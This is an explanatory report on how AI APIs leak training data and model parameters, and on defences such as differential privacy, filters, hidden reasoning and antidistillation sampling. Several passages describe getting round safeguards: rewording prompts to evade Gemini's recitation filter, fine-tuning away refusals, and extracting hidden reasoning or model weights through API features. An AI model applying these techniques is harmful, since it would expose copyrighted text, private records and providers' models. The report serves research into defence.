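Harry Potter is also an extreme case. Most of the thirteen books in the study were chosen because an open model had memorised them, yet most runs recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, reproduced more than 94% of four books, including George Orwell's *1984*. As a check, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published in July 2025, too late for any of the models to have trained on it, and none could continue its opening. The researchers notified the companies of their findings, and three months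 later, in December 2025, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. All four models now have successors.

Copies and quotations of a famous book appear all over the internet, so a model has many chances to memorise it, whereas a private letter may appear only once. The study is therefore strong evidence about the kind of text at issue in copyright cases, but much weaker evidence about personal records. Membership inference cannot supply the missing evidence, because it may show that a model trained on a text that the model cannot reproduce. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 training examples that their attack had correctly identified. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

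An answer can match a training document that the model has not memorised, because the model may guess a common phrase or repeat words from the prompt. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) checked for this by giving an open model Wikipedia passages, some from its training data and others too new for it to have seen. The model produced the next ten tokens of the unseen passages about 24% as often as those of the training passages, so roughly a quarter of the apparent recall was predictable text.

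To avoid such mistakes, Cooper and colleagues propose comparing each suspected passage with similar ones that the model has not seen. Suppose the model gives the suspected passage a higher probability than any of 99 unseen ones. If the suspected passage were also unseen, this would happen only 1% of the time, so the model has probably memorised it. Extracting it may still be impractical. In tests on books, a probability as low as $10^{-27}$ could be enough to show that a model had memorised a 50-token passage, but generating that passage would take about $10^{27}$ attempts on average.

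Matching rules also matter in a dispute over fine-tuning, the further training that several providers sell to customers. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu and Mireshghallah, 2026) reports that three leading models, once fine-tuned to expand plot summaries into full prose, reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Cooper, who also worked on the study of Harry Potter and other books, objects in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) that this percentage counts matches as short as five words. Researchers usually require about 37. The prompts were also detailed summaries of the passages the models were meant to recall, so a model could produce a short match by rearranging words it had just read.

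The published results support Cooper's objection. Liu and Mireshghallah claim that the model had memorised between 20% and 51% of the book in 24 of the 243 pairs of book and model, but in those 24 pairs no answer matched its passage for more than 20 words in a row. They did not test books published after the models were trained, which would have shown how many of the short matches were accidental. The 85–90% figure is therefore unreliable.

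Their longest matches, including one of more than 460 words, are harder to dismiss, and Cooper accepts that passages of this length were memorised. He also describes earlier work that recovered parts of *New York Times* articles by fine-tuning ChatGPT through OpenAI's public API. Training a model to refuse such requests leaves the memorised text in the model, so providers should expect some customers to be able to undo that training.

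### Removing duplicates and sensitive records

A developer can prevent some of these leaks by leaving sensitive information out of the training data. A credit model can be trained without names or account numbers. Removing them does not stop membership inference, since the remaining details may still be distinctive enough to test whether a particular person's record was in the training data. For a language model, the developer also has to find the sensitive passages among trillions of tokens. Google filtered certain personal information out of the data for its Gemma 2 models and tried to reduce recitation, but still detected some memorised text in their answers.

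Removing duplicates helps because models memorise repeated text more readily. Hayes and colleagues tested how repetition affects membership inference while keeping the total amount of training constant. The attack's AUC was 0.620 against a model trained once on the whole dataset and 0.744 against one trained twice on half of it. Repetition therefore improved the attack's guesses on average, but it did not make the attack more successful at very low false-positive rates, so the attack could not identify more records with near certainty.

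Removing exact copies from the training data is fairly simple, but it misses web pages that differ only in a heading or a few words. Thousands of quotations from a popular novel may also remain after the developer has deleted all but one full copy. A record that appears only once can still leak, so a developer who wants a guarantee has to change the training procedure.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let $M$ be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

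$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy. $\delta$ is a small extra allowance, which developers set close to zero. With $\varepsilon = 1$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.72. If a result has a 10% chance without a patient's record, it has at most about a 27.2% chance with the record, ignoring $\delta$. The rule also applies with the datasets swapped, so the chance with the record cannot fall below about 3.7%.

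The definition also limits membership inference. Let $S$ be the set of models that would lead an attacker to conclude that the patient was in the data. The probability that training produces a model in $S$ is the attack's true-positive rate if the patient's record is included, and its false-positive rate if it is not. With $\varepsilon = 1$, no attack with a false-positive rate of 1% can have a true-positive rate above about 2.7%. An attacker who initially believes there is a 50% chance the patient was in the data can end up at most about 73% sure.

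Developers usually achieve this by modifying ordinary training, which works out how each record in a batch would change the model's parameters and applies the average change. Private training caps each record's contribution, then adds enough random noise to obscure any single one. Large batches help because the combined contribution of many records stands out more clearly from the noise.

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with 1 billion parameters, trained from scratch with differential privacy. Each batch contained about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The guarantee is $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$, which would limit an attack with a 1% false-positive rate to a true-positive rate of about 7.4%. Google also gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and compared its output with the next 50. It found no exact or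 approximate matches, whereas every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy produced some.

This privacy guarantee considerably reduced the model's accuracy. The table compares VaultGemma's scores on four standard tests with those of Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size without the guarantee, and GPT-2, a much older and somewhat larger OpenAI model.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
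|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.78% | 71.34% | 51.10% |
| HellaSwag (completing a description) | 39.09% | 61.04% | 47.91% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.16% | 49.28% | not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24% | 39.75% | 6.00% |

The largest gap is in general knowledge, which makes sense because an obscure fact may appear in only a few records, and private training limits how much the model can learn from each. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found a similar weakness in longer answers. VaultGemma's factual accuracy averaged 43.2% on AI topics and 39.5% on science topics, compared with 51.9% and 50.4% for Gemma 3. Some of the difference may come from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 training recipe, but the gap is still too large for a company selling a general assistant to ignore. A model of a rare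 disease could lose even more accuracy, because noise that obscures one patient among a few hundred would also obscure much of what the others have in common.

The guarantee also protects only each 1,024-token sequence, not each person or document. Google included some documents up to seven times and counted each repeat separately. For $k$ copies of a sequence, the guarantee weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $k\varepsilon$, so seven copies raise the limit on $e^{\varepsilon}$ from about 7.4 to about 1.2 million, which is no protection in practice. A developer using differential privacy therefore still has to remove duplicates. The guarantee also does not prevent the inference about warfarin patients if the link between genes and dose appears in enough other people's records.

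Many businesses will start from an existing language model and use differential privacy only when they fine-tune it on their own records. A hospital, for example, can protect its patients this way without having to train a whole model with differential privacy. However, this does not protect people whose details the original model has already memorised.

### Filters for recalled text

A provider can also compare each answer with a collection of protected text and block any that match. Ahmed and colleagues encountered such a filter on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which began returning empty replies with a link to a page about reciting copyrighted material. They largely got round it by changing their wording and some settings that any customer controls. With the other models, they often made hundreds of requests without triggering a filter.

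An extractor can assemble a book from answers that are each too short to look suspicious, so a filter that checks one answer at a time may miss it. Changing a few words can also defeat a filter that looks for exact matches. If the provider loosens the matching, the filter will block more legitimate quotations and stock phrases.

Filters are even less suitable for private records. A provider can keep an index of published novels, but to recognise a patient's record it would have to store the record, or something derived from it, alongside a publicly accessible system. A filter that blocks only text from the training data could also leak information, because anyone who gets the model to repeat a passage can learn from the blocked answer that the passage was in the training set.

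### Private training does not protect the model

Differential privacy does not stop anyone from copying the model. Tramèr and colleagues show this with a training procedure for logistic regression that discards the data and sets every weight and the constant to zero. No record can affect the result, so the procedure is perfectly private, with $\varepsilon = 0$. The model returns a confidence value of 0.5 for every input, and an extractor can solve for its parameters as easily as for those of any other logistic regression.

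Differential privacy limits how much a model depends on any one record, but not how much an outsider can learn about the model. Google published all of VaultGemma's parameters, for example, and its privacy guarantee still holds. The guarantee would also cover any copy of a differentially private model that an extractor made from its answers alone. People in the training data would therefore keep their protection after a successful extraction, but the owner would still lose the model's confidentiality.

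Tramèr and colleagues suggest applying differential privacy to the parameters instead, so that answers from two models with slightly different parameters would be hard to tell apart. They leave open how this would work and how much privacy it would require. It would also add uncertainty to the answers the customer is paying for.

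## Choosing what each answer contains

A provider that wants to protect its model can start by returning less in each answer. A response may contain a label, a confidence value, logprobs, an explanation and some account of the model's reasoning, and the provider can remove or coarsen most of these. But each has legitimate uses, and some restrictions hurt customers more than they hinder people trying to extract the model.

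### Confidence values

A classifier has to return a label, because that is what the customer pays for. A confidence value lets customers decide how much risk to take. A lender that loses heavily on each default might approve only applicants whose chance of repaying is above 0.95, while another lender might accept 0.8. A hospital might send every case scored between 0.3 and 0.7 to a doctor.

Customers also need confidence values to check calibration, which is whether predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. If the model gives 1,000 borrowers a 0.9 chance of repaying and only 820 repay, it is overconfident in that range, and the lender can correct for this. A lender who receives only labels can count the bad loans but can't tell which scores were misleading.

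The numbers in an answer that let an extractor solve for the model's parameters also help with attacks on privacy. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on a model that recognised the faces of 40 people. Reconstructing all 40 faces by querying the model directly would have taken about 800,000 queries. They instead used 41,216 queries to copy the model, then reconstructed the faces from the copy, and the images looked the same as those made with the original.

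Rounding the confidence values seems a natural compromise. In the earlier example, three exact values were enough to recover the model's weights of 2 and −1 and its constant of 0.5. Suppose the provider now rounds the values to two decimals.

| Input | Exact value | Rounded value | Log-odds of the rounded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 0.92 | 2.44 |
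| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | 0.38 | −0.49 |

The same subtraction as before gives weights of about 1.95 and −0.98 and a constant of 0.49. For the input (1, 1), the copy returns 0.812 and the original returns 0.818. The labels match even more closely than the probabilities, because rounding has shrunk all three numbers by nearly the same proportion, which hardly moves the line between "yes" and "no".

In tests on larger models, Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding confidence scores to four or five decimals had no effect on their attack. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack but did not defeat it.

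Rounding a predicted probability hides the most information when the probability is close to 0 or 1. A rounded value of 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, so the log-odds could be anywhere between 4.18 and 5.29. For a rounded value of 0.50, they lie between −0.02 and 0.02. An extractor who can invent inputs will therefore choose ones that produce probabilities near 0.5, or send extra queries so that the rounding errors partly cancel.

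Honest customers can't choose their cases like this. A fraud detector may give one card payment a risk of 0.0004 and another a risk of 0.004. Rounded to two decimals, both become 0.00, although the second payment is ten times as risky and may be the one worth checking. Two decimals would be enough for most loan decisions, but they would make this detector much less useful.

### Labels alone

Even if the provider removes confidence values altogether, the extractor can search for the inputs at which the label changes. The model in the example returns "yes" when $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5$ is above zero. With $x_1$ held at 0, it returns "yes" for $x_2 = 0$ and "no" for $x_2 = 1$. Ten more queries, each halving the remaining range, show that the label changes at $x_2 = 0.5$, to within a thousandth. The same search with $x_1 = 1$ finds a change at $x_2 = 2.5$. These two points determine the whole line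 between "yes" and "no", so the extractor can predict every label.

Labels don't reveal the model's probabilities. Weights of 4 and −2 with a constant of 1 would give the same labels but more extreme probabilities. A fraudster who only wants to know which applications will pass doesn't need the probabilities, but someone who wants to resell a scoring service does.

Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek had already published an attack of this kind on linear models. When Tramèr and colleagues tried it on their logistic regressions, it needed about 2,050 queries on average. They needed fewer when they trained a rough copy on random inputs, sent the inputs that the copy classified with the least confidence, and retrained it on the answers. The table compares this method with solving equations from confidence values. Its costs apply Google's 2016 minimum price to the average number of queries.

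| Type of model | Queries with confidence values | Queries with labels only | Cost with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 827 | $0.41 |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 | about 26,000 | $13 |

The copies made from labels agreed with the originals on more than 99% of inputs. Removing confidence values made extraction up to 100 times as expensive, but the starting cost was so low that extraction still cost only $13. The same increase would matter much more if each query cost a dollar.

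Label-only answers give better protection when the extractor can't invent inputs. Both extraction methods depend on finding cases close to the decision boundary, and someone who can only submit real borrowers' data has to wait for such cases to turn up. Decision trees may also be harder to copy from labels, because the attack on trees used confidence values to tell one leaf from another. Tramèr and colleagues did not test label-only extraction of trees, but they expected retraining to work badly on them.

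### A spam score that reached the sender

A provider may also expose a score to people who were never meant to see it. Proofpoint, an American email-security company, recorded spam scores in email headers, which most readers never look at. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the American government's database of software flaws, describes how an outsider could collect these scores, build a copy of the spam classifier, and use it to write malicious emails that scored well.

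The sender of an email does not normally see headers that the recipient's filter adds. However, some customers' mail systems, which sat behind the filter, returned undeliverable messages with the header still attached. A sender could therefore write to a nonexistent address and read the filter's score in the reply.

In *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint accepts that the flaw affected every version of its Email Protection product but rates its severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The copied score was an interim one that the product did not use directly to block spam. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers ran a second engine that adjusted its scoring to each recipient. These are good reasons to expect a copy to go out of date soon, although they come from the company whose product was at fault. A spammer who can improve even one of several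 scores still has some advantage.

Proofpoint mainly recommended checking that the recipient exists before passing a message on, which prevents the revealing replies. Removing the header was optional. Customers used the header to see scoring results in their other systems, and Proofpoint said the filter would work just as well without it. Checking recipients seems better because it hides the score from outsiders while administrators can still use it.

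### Explanations

An explanation can reveal more about a model than a confidence value does. If an API reported how much each input added to the log-odds, the example model would return +2 and −1 for the input (1, 1). Those are its two weights, and the confidence value then gives the constant. One answer with an explanation can therefore replace three answers with only a confidence value, and for a logistic regression with 100 inputs it could replace 101.

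Explanations can also make neural networks easier to copy. Some use the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each input changes very slightly. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Smitha Milli and others that access to gradients is enough to copy a two-layer network almost exactly.

Even a list of the inputs a model used can help someone extract it. BigML's replies named the features that a decision tree had tested, which a customer might reasonably want to know. Tramèr and colleagues traced trees by sending queries with blank fields, and used this list to learn which feature came next.

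The reason codes that come with credit scores reveal less about the model, because they leave out the size of each effect. Someone who has been refused a loan can use "too many recent late payments" to find an error in their file or improve their chances, without knowing the model's exact weight for late payments. Leaving out the amounts therefore does applicants little harm, but leaving out the reasons would be a serious loss, because the lender would have no explanation to pass on.

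The lender itself may need more detail, such as how much each input contributed to a decision. If a model starts refusing most self-employed applicants, these amounts would help show whether one input is responsible. The provider could supply them for the lender's past applicants but not for cases that callers make up.

### Logprobs and logit bias

Developers who use language models rely on logprobs much as others rely on confidence values. With logprobs, they can flag passages where the model was unsure, or turn the model into a classifier by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Logit bias, which makes chosen tokens more or less likely, can keep answers to a fixed list or format. Carlini and colleagues used logprobs and logit bias together to recover the final layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models.

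The simplest defence the paper discusses is to remove logit bias. A provider could also replace it with a list of banned tokens, which would block the attack but still allow some of its uses. A milder measure is to let a request use logit bias or return log probabilities, but not both. This would make the attack about ten times as expensive, but for ada that would only raise the cost of the queries from $4 to about $40.

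Letting callers set a logit bias leaks information even when the API returns no logprobs. Suppose the model's first choice is "cat", with a logit of 5, and "dog" has a logit of 3. The caller raises the bias on "dog" until the model writes "dog" instead. This happens just above 2, so the caller learns that the gap between the two logits is 2. The caller can then repeat the search for the rest of the vocabulary.

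Carlini and colleagues also considered a very restrictive API, which returns the logprob of the top token only and lets the caller do nothing more than lower a token's logit by 1. If the top token has probability $p_{\text{top}}$ and the lowered token had probability $p$, the top token's probability rises to

$$p'_{\text{top}} = \frac{p_{\text{top}}}{1 - p\,(1 - 1/e)}$$

A caller who sees the top probability rise from 0.60 to 0.6405 can calculate that $p$ is about 0.10. For a rare token, the rise is tiny and hard to measure accurately.

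The table shows how many queries each version of the attack needed to recover one logit and how precise the recovered value was. Each additional bit of precision halves the error.

| What the API allows | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Five logprobs and free use of logit bias | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| One logprob, and lowering a logit by 1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| No logprobs, free use of logit bias | 3.7 | 18.0 |

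Removing logprobs while keeping logit bias would therefore take away a feature that many honest developers want without stopping the attack. Removing logit bias would stop it, but a smaller group of developers would lose the close control they need over the output.

After the attack, OpenAI and Google made changes of the kind that Carlini and colleagues suggested. According to its reference page, OpenAI still offers logprobs for the twenty most likely tokens, compared with five in the attack, so it presumably does not rely on a shorter list for protection.

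OpenAI had imposed another useful restriction in 2023, when it stopped callers from combining logprobs with "echo", an option that repeated the prompt in the reply. Callers had used the combination to get logprobs for their own text, which are needed for strong membership inference and some kinds of distillation. The change did not affect most customers, but researchers lost a direct way to check whether a commercial model had memorised a document.

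### What hidden reasoning can teach a copy

Withholding a language model's reasoning makes its mistakes harder to trace. Suppose an agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, books a flight for the wrong day. The customer can see the booking but cannot tell whether the model misread the date or ignored an instruction. A summary of the reasoning may help, but it can omit the step that went wrong.

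OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, argues for withholding a model's reasoning on the grounds that it is valuable for training another model. OpenAI is particularly concerned about cybersecurity, where a student model trained on harmless programming tasks could apply the same skills to attacks that the teacher model would refuse to help with.

To test how much the exact reasoning adds, OpenAI fine-tuned two copies of a student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy learned from the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other from what customers can normally see, which is the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the record of the teacher's tool use.

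After this fine-tuning, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests. The advantage became much smaller after both students went through reinforcement learning. According to *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), an article in the Spanish newspaper OKDIARIO, the student with the exact reasoning stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computing tested. With less computing, the student trained on summaries did better. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes the same result more favourably, saying the advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets", meaning when the student could do more computing for each answer.

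A plausible explanation is that exact reasoning trains a student model to reason at length, which helps only if it has room to finish its reasoning. According to OKDIARIO, OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of skills useful for cyberattacks. The results support this for an extractor with plenty of computing power, probably the kind OpenAI worries about most. They give much less support to the idea that a good copy requires the hidden reasoning. OpenAI ran the test itself, and it has commercial reasons to keep the reasoning secret whatever the effect on safety.

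Outside researchers have since shown that a model can learn from a stronger one without seeing its hidden reasoning. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained small models on a stronger model's actions and left the space for reasoning empty. They penalised each small model for drifting too far from its original behaviour on text it had written itself, so that it would keep its own way of reasoning. After training, the small models acted more like the stronger model and could still reason in their own style.

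Their main test was AppWorld, a set of tasks that agents carry out in simulated apps. The student in the table is Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The first teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, is also open, while GPT-5.6 Luna is a closed OpenAI model.

| Training material | Tasks completed on AppWorld |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B's actions | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-27B's actions and short summaries of its reasoning | 35% |
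| GPT-5.6 Luna's visible outputs and the summaries from its API | 48% |

The same training on GPT-5.6 Luna raised the student's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, from 3% to 28%. The student still failed more than half of the tasks on both tests, and exact reasoning might have taught it more, but these are large gains from material that any API customer receives.

With the open teacher, adding summaries raised the gain from 11 to 28 percentage points. A provider that returns summaries therefore reveals much of what it hoped to protect. Returning no readable reasoning, as Anthropic does by default on its newer models, gives extractors less to learn from, though they can still learn from the model's actions. It also deprives honest customers of their only account of the reasoning.

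### Keeping the reasoning hidden

Withholding a model's reasoning from the normal response only helps if callers can't get it another way. In August 2026, The Indian Express article *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* reported that outside researchers had recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and that the companies had since changed their APIs to counter the method.

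OpenAI trains its later models to explain their answers but refuse requests for their reasoning. It uses classifiers to check the models' inputs and outputs, including data they send to other tools. It also ties the reasoning to the conversation that produced it. According to *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the API discards later reasoning if someone changes an earlier message. This may inconvenience honest developers whose software edits or shortens old messages to save money.

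OpenAI tested these protections with automated attacks that adapted to the model's responses. IT之家 reports that the results combine attacks by six models. The table gives the average success rates.

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

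The first row shows a 270-fold improvement, but an extractor will use whichever attack works best. The best attack used to be the first kind, at 54.0%, and is now the second, at 0.9%, so the extractor's best success rate has fallen by a factor of 60. If these were the success rates of single attempts, collecting 100,000 pieces of reasoning would once have taken about 185,000 attempts and would now take about 11 million, which would be expensive and hard to hide.

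This is a big improvement against the attacks that OpenAI tried. The figures are much weaker evidence about attacks that it did not think of, and earlier in the year researchers recovered hidden reasoning with a method that three companies had failed to block. The success rates also don't measure how often the safeguards block ordinary requests, which a customer would need to know to judge whether the safeguards are worth having. A student who asks a model to show its working in a mathematics problem wants something close to what an extractor wants, and a classifier could easily confuse the two.

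### The cost to auditors

An auditor who checks a model from outside needs much of the information that helps an extractor. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score above 0.80, and an auditor wants to know whether the model treats certain neighbourhoods unfairly. The auditor submits two applications that differ only in the postcode, and one scores 0.91 and the other 0.84. The auditor can see this difference if the API returns confidence values, but if it returns only labels, both applications come back as "approve".

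To find the same bias from labels, the auditor has to look for applicants so close to the cut-off between "approve" and "refuse" that a change of postcode reverses the decision. That takes many more queries, most of them near the cut-off, and an extractor copying a model from labels queries it in the same way. A provider that returns only labels to stop extraction may therefore make honest auditors look more like extractors. It would do better to keep the public response sparse and give confidence values to auditors whose identity and purpose it has checked.

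## Altering or marking answers to hinder and trace copying

A provider can also return complete answers but alter their content. Some alterations make the answers worse as training data, so that a model trained on them learns little. Others leave a mark that will show up in the trained model, so that the provider can later recognise it as a copy. Making the answers worse as training data usually also makes them somewhat worse for honest customers. A mark can be nearly harmless, but it doesn't prevent copying.

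### Misleading confidence values

Researchers first tried to make classifiers' answers less useful for copying. An extractor who trains a copy on a classifier's confidence values adjusts the copy so that its values move closer to the provider's. In 2020, Orekondy and colleagues published prediction poisoning, which, as *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) explains, changes the provider's values so that this adjustment goes as far as possible in the wrong direction.

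Suppose a classifier chooses between three diagnoses, and a partly trained copy is learning from its answer about one patient.

| Diagnosis | Copy's current value | Honest answer | Altered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The unaltered answer would raise the copy's value for A. The altered answer still ranks A first, but it lowers the copy's value for A and raises its value for C. A customer who uses only the top label is unaffected. But a hospital that sends every case below 0.60 to a doctor would now send this one, and its records would show much lower confidence than the model actually had.

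An extractor can avoid the misleading numbers by using only the labels. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) notes that defences of this kind fail against such copying. It also cites theoretical work arguing that any reasonably accurate model leaks enough to make extraction possible, even if the provider randomises its answers. Stronger poisoning also changes some labels. In *Black-Box Dissector*'s tests, a classifier of small photographs kept its accuracy of 91.56% under mild poisoning but fell to 89.45% under a stronger setting. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) later found alterations that misdirect the copy's training more than the original method did.

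A provider can also give wrong answers only to suspicious queries. Kariyappa (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, observed that extractors usually send inputs unlike the model's training data, because they have to invent inputs or borrow them from elsewhere. Answering those inputs incorrectly reduced the copy's accuracy by up to 40%, while accuracy for honest users fell by less than 0.5%.

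That small average loss could still fall heavily on a few people. A hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data would also send unusual inputs, so the defence could mistake it for an extractor. The model is probably already least reliable for these patients.

### Antidistillation sampling

Providers have more room to alter a language model's answers, because the model can express the same answer in many ways. It picks each token at random, choosing likelier tokens more often. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) shifts this choice towards tokens that would be poor training data for a model meant to copy the original.

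The provider doesn't know what student the extractor will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, or proxy. It first measures the proxy's loss $\ell$ (its error on some task, such as mathematics problems) and computes $g$, the direction in which a change to the proxy's parameters $\theta_P$ would increase that loss fastest. It then makes a second version of the proxy, damaged very slightly in that direction. For each possible next token $x$, it compares the two versions:

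$$\hat{\Delta}(x) = \frac{\log p(x;\, \theta_P + \varepsilon g) - \log p(x;\, \theta_P)}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small number that sets the size of the damage, and every probability depends on the text so far. If the damaged proxy finds a token more likely than the intact one does, $\hat{\Delta}$ is positive, and training the proxy on that token would push it towards the damage. The teacher, with parameters $\theta_T$, then chooses its next token with probability

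$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\left(\frac{\log p(x;\, \theta_T)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\hat{\Delta}(x)\right)$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how random the choice is, $\lambda$ controls the strength of the defence, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that at one step of a problem, the teacher gives "add" a probability of 0.6 and "subtract" 0.4. With $\tau = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$, and $\hat{\Delta}$ equal to −1 for "add" and +1 for "subtract", the probabilities become about 0.36 and 0.64. If "add" was the right step, the teacher will now usually take the wrong one. Tokens to which the teacher gives a probability near zero stay rare unless $\lambda$ is large, which keeps most of the text plausible.

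Savani and colleagues tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter teacher from DeepSeek and a 3-billion-parameter student from Meta's Llama family. They used a Qwen model as the proxy, so the defence was not designed for the student's model family. On both GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and the harder MATH, students learned much less from the altered text than from ordinary text produced at the same teacher accuracy.

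The comparison method was to raise the teacher's temperature, which also produces poor training text. This cruder method had to cut the teacher's accuracy to 20% to bring the student below its score before distillation, while antidistillation sampling did so with the teacher's accuracy at 70%.

That is a much better trade, but a provider could hardly sell a model that had become so much worse at school mathematics. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, report that on GSM8K the teacher's accuracy drops by 20% and the student's by 40%. The defence also takes computing power, since the proxy must make two extra calculations for every token. *The Distillation Game* (2026) measured an overhead on GSM8K of about 2.9 times the teacher's own running time for the strongest existing defence, and about 1.6 times for the method it proposes.

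### Rewriting the reasoning

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) alter the teacher model's output without changing the model itself. A second language model rewrites the teacher's reasoning so that it is poor training material for a student model but still reads sensibly and reaches the same answer. To find a good rewriting instruction, the researchers had another model propose many candidates and scored each by how much it reduced the accuracy of several proxy students.

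Students trained on the rewritten text scored below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, up to 61% worse than students trained on the original text. The drop was larger for more capable students. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes.

The rewriting helped customers and badly hurt extractors in large part because of the choice of models. The teacher had 7 billion parameters and the rewriter, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had about 120 billion. A company protecting its strongest model has no stronger one to correct its answers. A weaker rewriter might add mistakes instead, and even a good one adds cost and delay to each answer. Customers would also be reading deliberately poor reasoning, which matters to a student who wants to learn from it or a doctor who wants to check it. A provider that withholds its model's reasoning avoids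 this problem but has less text to rewrite.

### When the student adapts

The first tests of these defences assumed an extractor who collects the answers, trains on them once and stops. Libon and colleagues gave the student's trainer some ordinary flexibility in preparing the data and using the API. In the most favourable conditions, the harm that antidistillation sampling did to the student's performance fell from about 40% to a few per cent. With some of the stronger settings, the trainer needed no more queries than an honest customer would need to get correct answers from the weakened teacher. *The Distillation Game* found a similar gap on GSM8K and MATH, where adaptive students scored roughly 50% higher than students in the usual tests.

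An extractor's ordinary training may undo the defence, even if the extractor isn't trying to get past it. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained students on text altered by antidistillation sampling, then gave them the kind of further training that developers normally use. They tried three strengths of alteration, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the first two, the students ended up almost level with one that had learned from unaltered text and did better than one that had skipped distillation, so the altered answers were still worth collecting. The damage lasted only at the highest strength, where the teacher was wrong most of the time.

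The student models in that comparison had only half a billion parameters and were trained only on mathematics, so the result may not carry over to large models or other subjects. Still, it would be unwise for a provider to rely on damage that disappeared so easily in a small test, because the damage would have to last through months of training that the provider can neither see nor influence.

Trace rewriting may hold up better. Ma and colleagues report that it still had a strong effect on student models that adapted to it, though they were testing their own method. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a lighter defence that corrupts the style of the reasoning. Its effect on GSM8K persisted after an older paraphrasing program was used to clean the text, but a serious extractor would have a stronger tool. *DistillGuard* (2026) compared several defences against unsophisticated extractors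 only, and it treats its measurements as upper limits on the protection. The same caution applies to most published figures.

Libon and colleagues argue that an overrated defence can be worse than none, because a company that believes its model is safe may stop looking for better protection.

### Marks that a copy inherits

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output. In a method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the provider selects part of the vocabulary, often called the "green" tokens, and makes the model slightly more likely to use them. A reader notices nothing, but someone who knows the list can count the green tokens. If they make up a share $\gamma$ of the tokens in ordinary text, and a text of $T$ tokens contains $G$ of them, the test computes

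$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Suppose half of the tokens in unmarked text are green, and a text of 400 tokens contains 240 green ones. Unmarked text of that length would contain about 200, so $z = 4$. If each token were an independent draw, unmarked text would reach that value about once in 32,000 tries.

The pattern can survive distillation because a student trained on answers with too many green tokens also learns to overuse them, though usually less strongly. Suppose 52% of the student's tokens are green, compared with 60% of the teacher's. The provider then needs 10,000 tokens of the student's output to reach $z = 4$, instead of the 400 it would need at the teacher's rate.

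A model that was not copied can more easily resemble a copy when the inherited pattern is weak. A model that happened to prefer green tokens by the same two percentage points would also fail the test. Ma and colleagues found this trade-off in most earlier watermarks for APIs, which rely on token statistics. One that replaced words with synonyms detected copies well but had an unacceptably high rate of false alarms. Javaheri and colleagues point out that rephrasing also tends to break subtle patterns in text.

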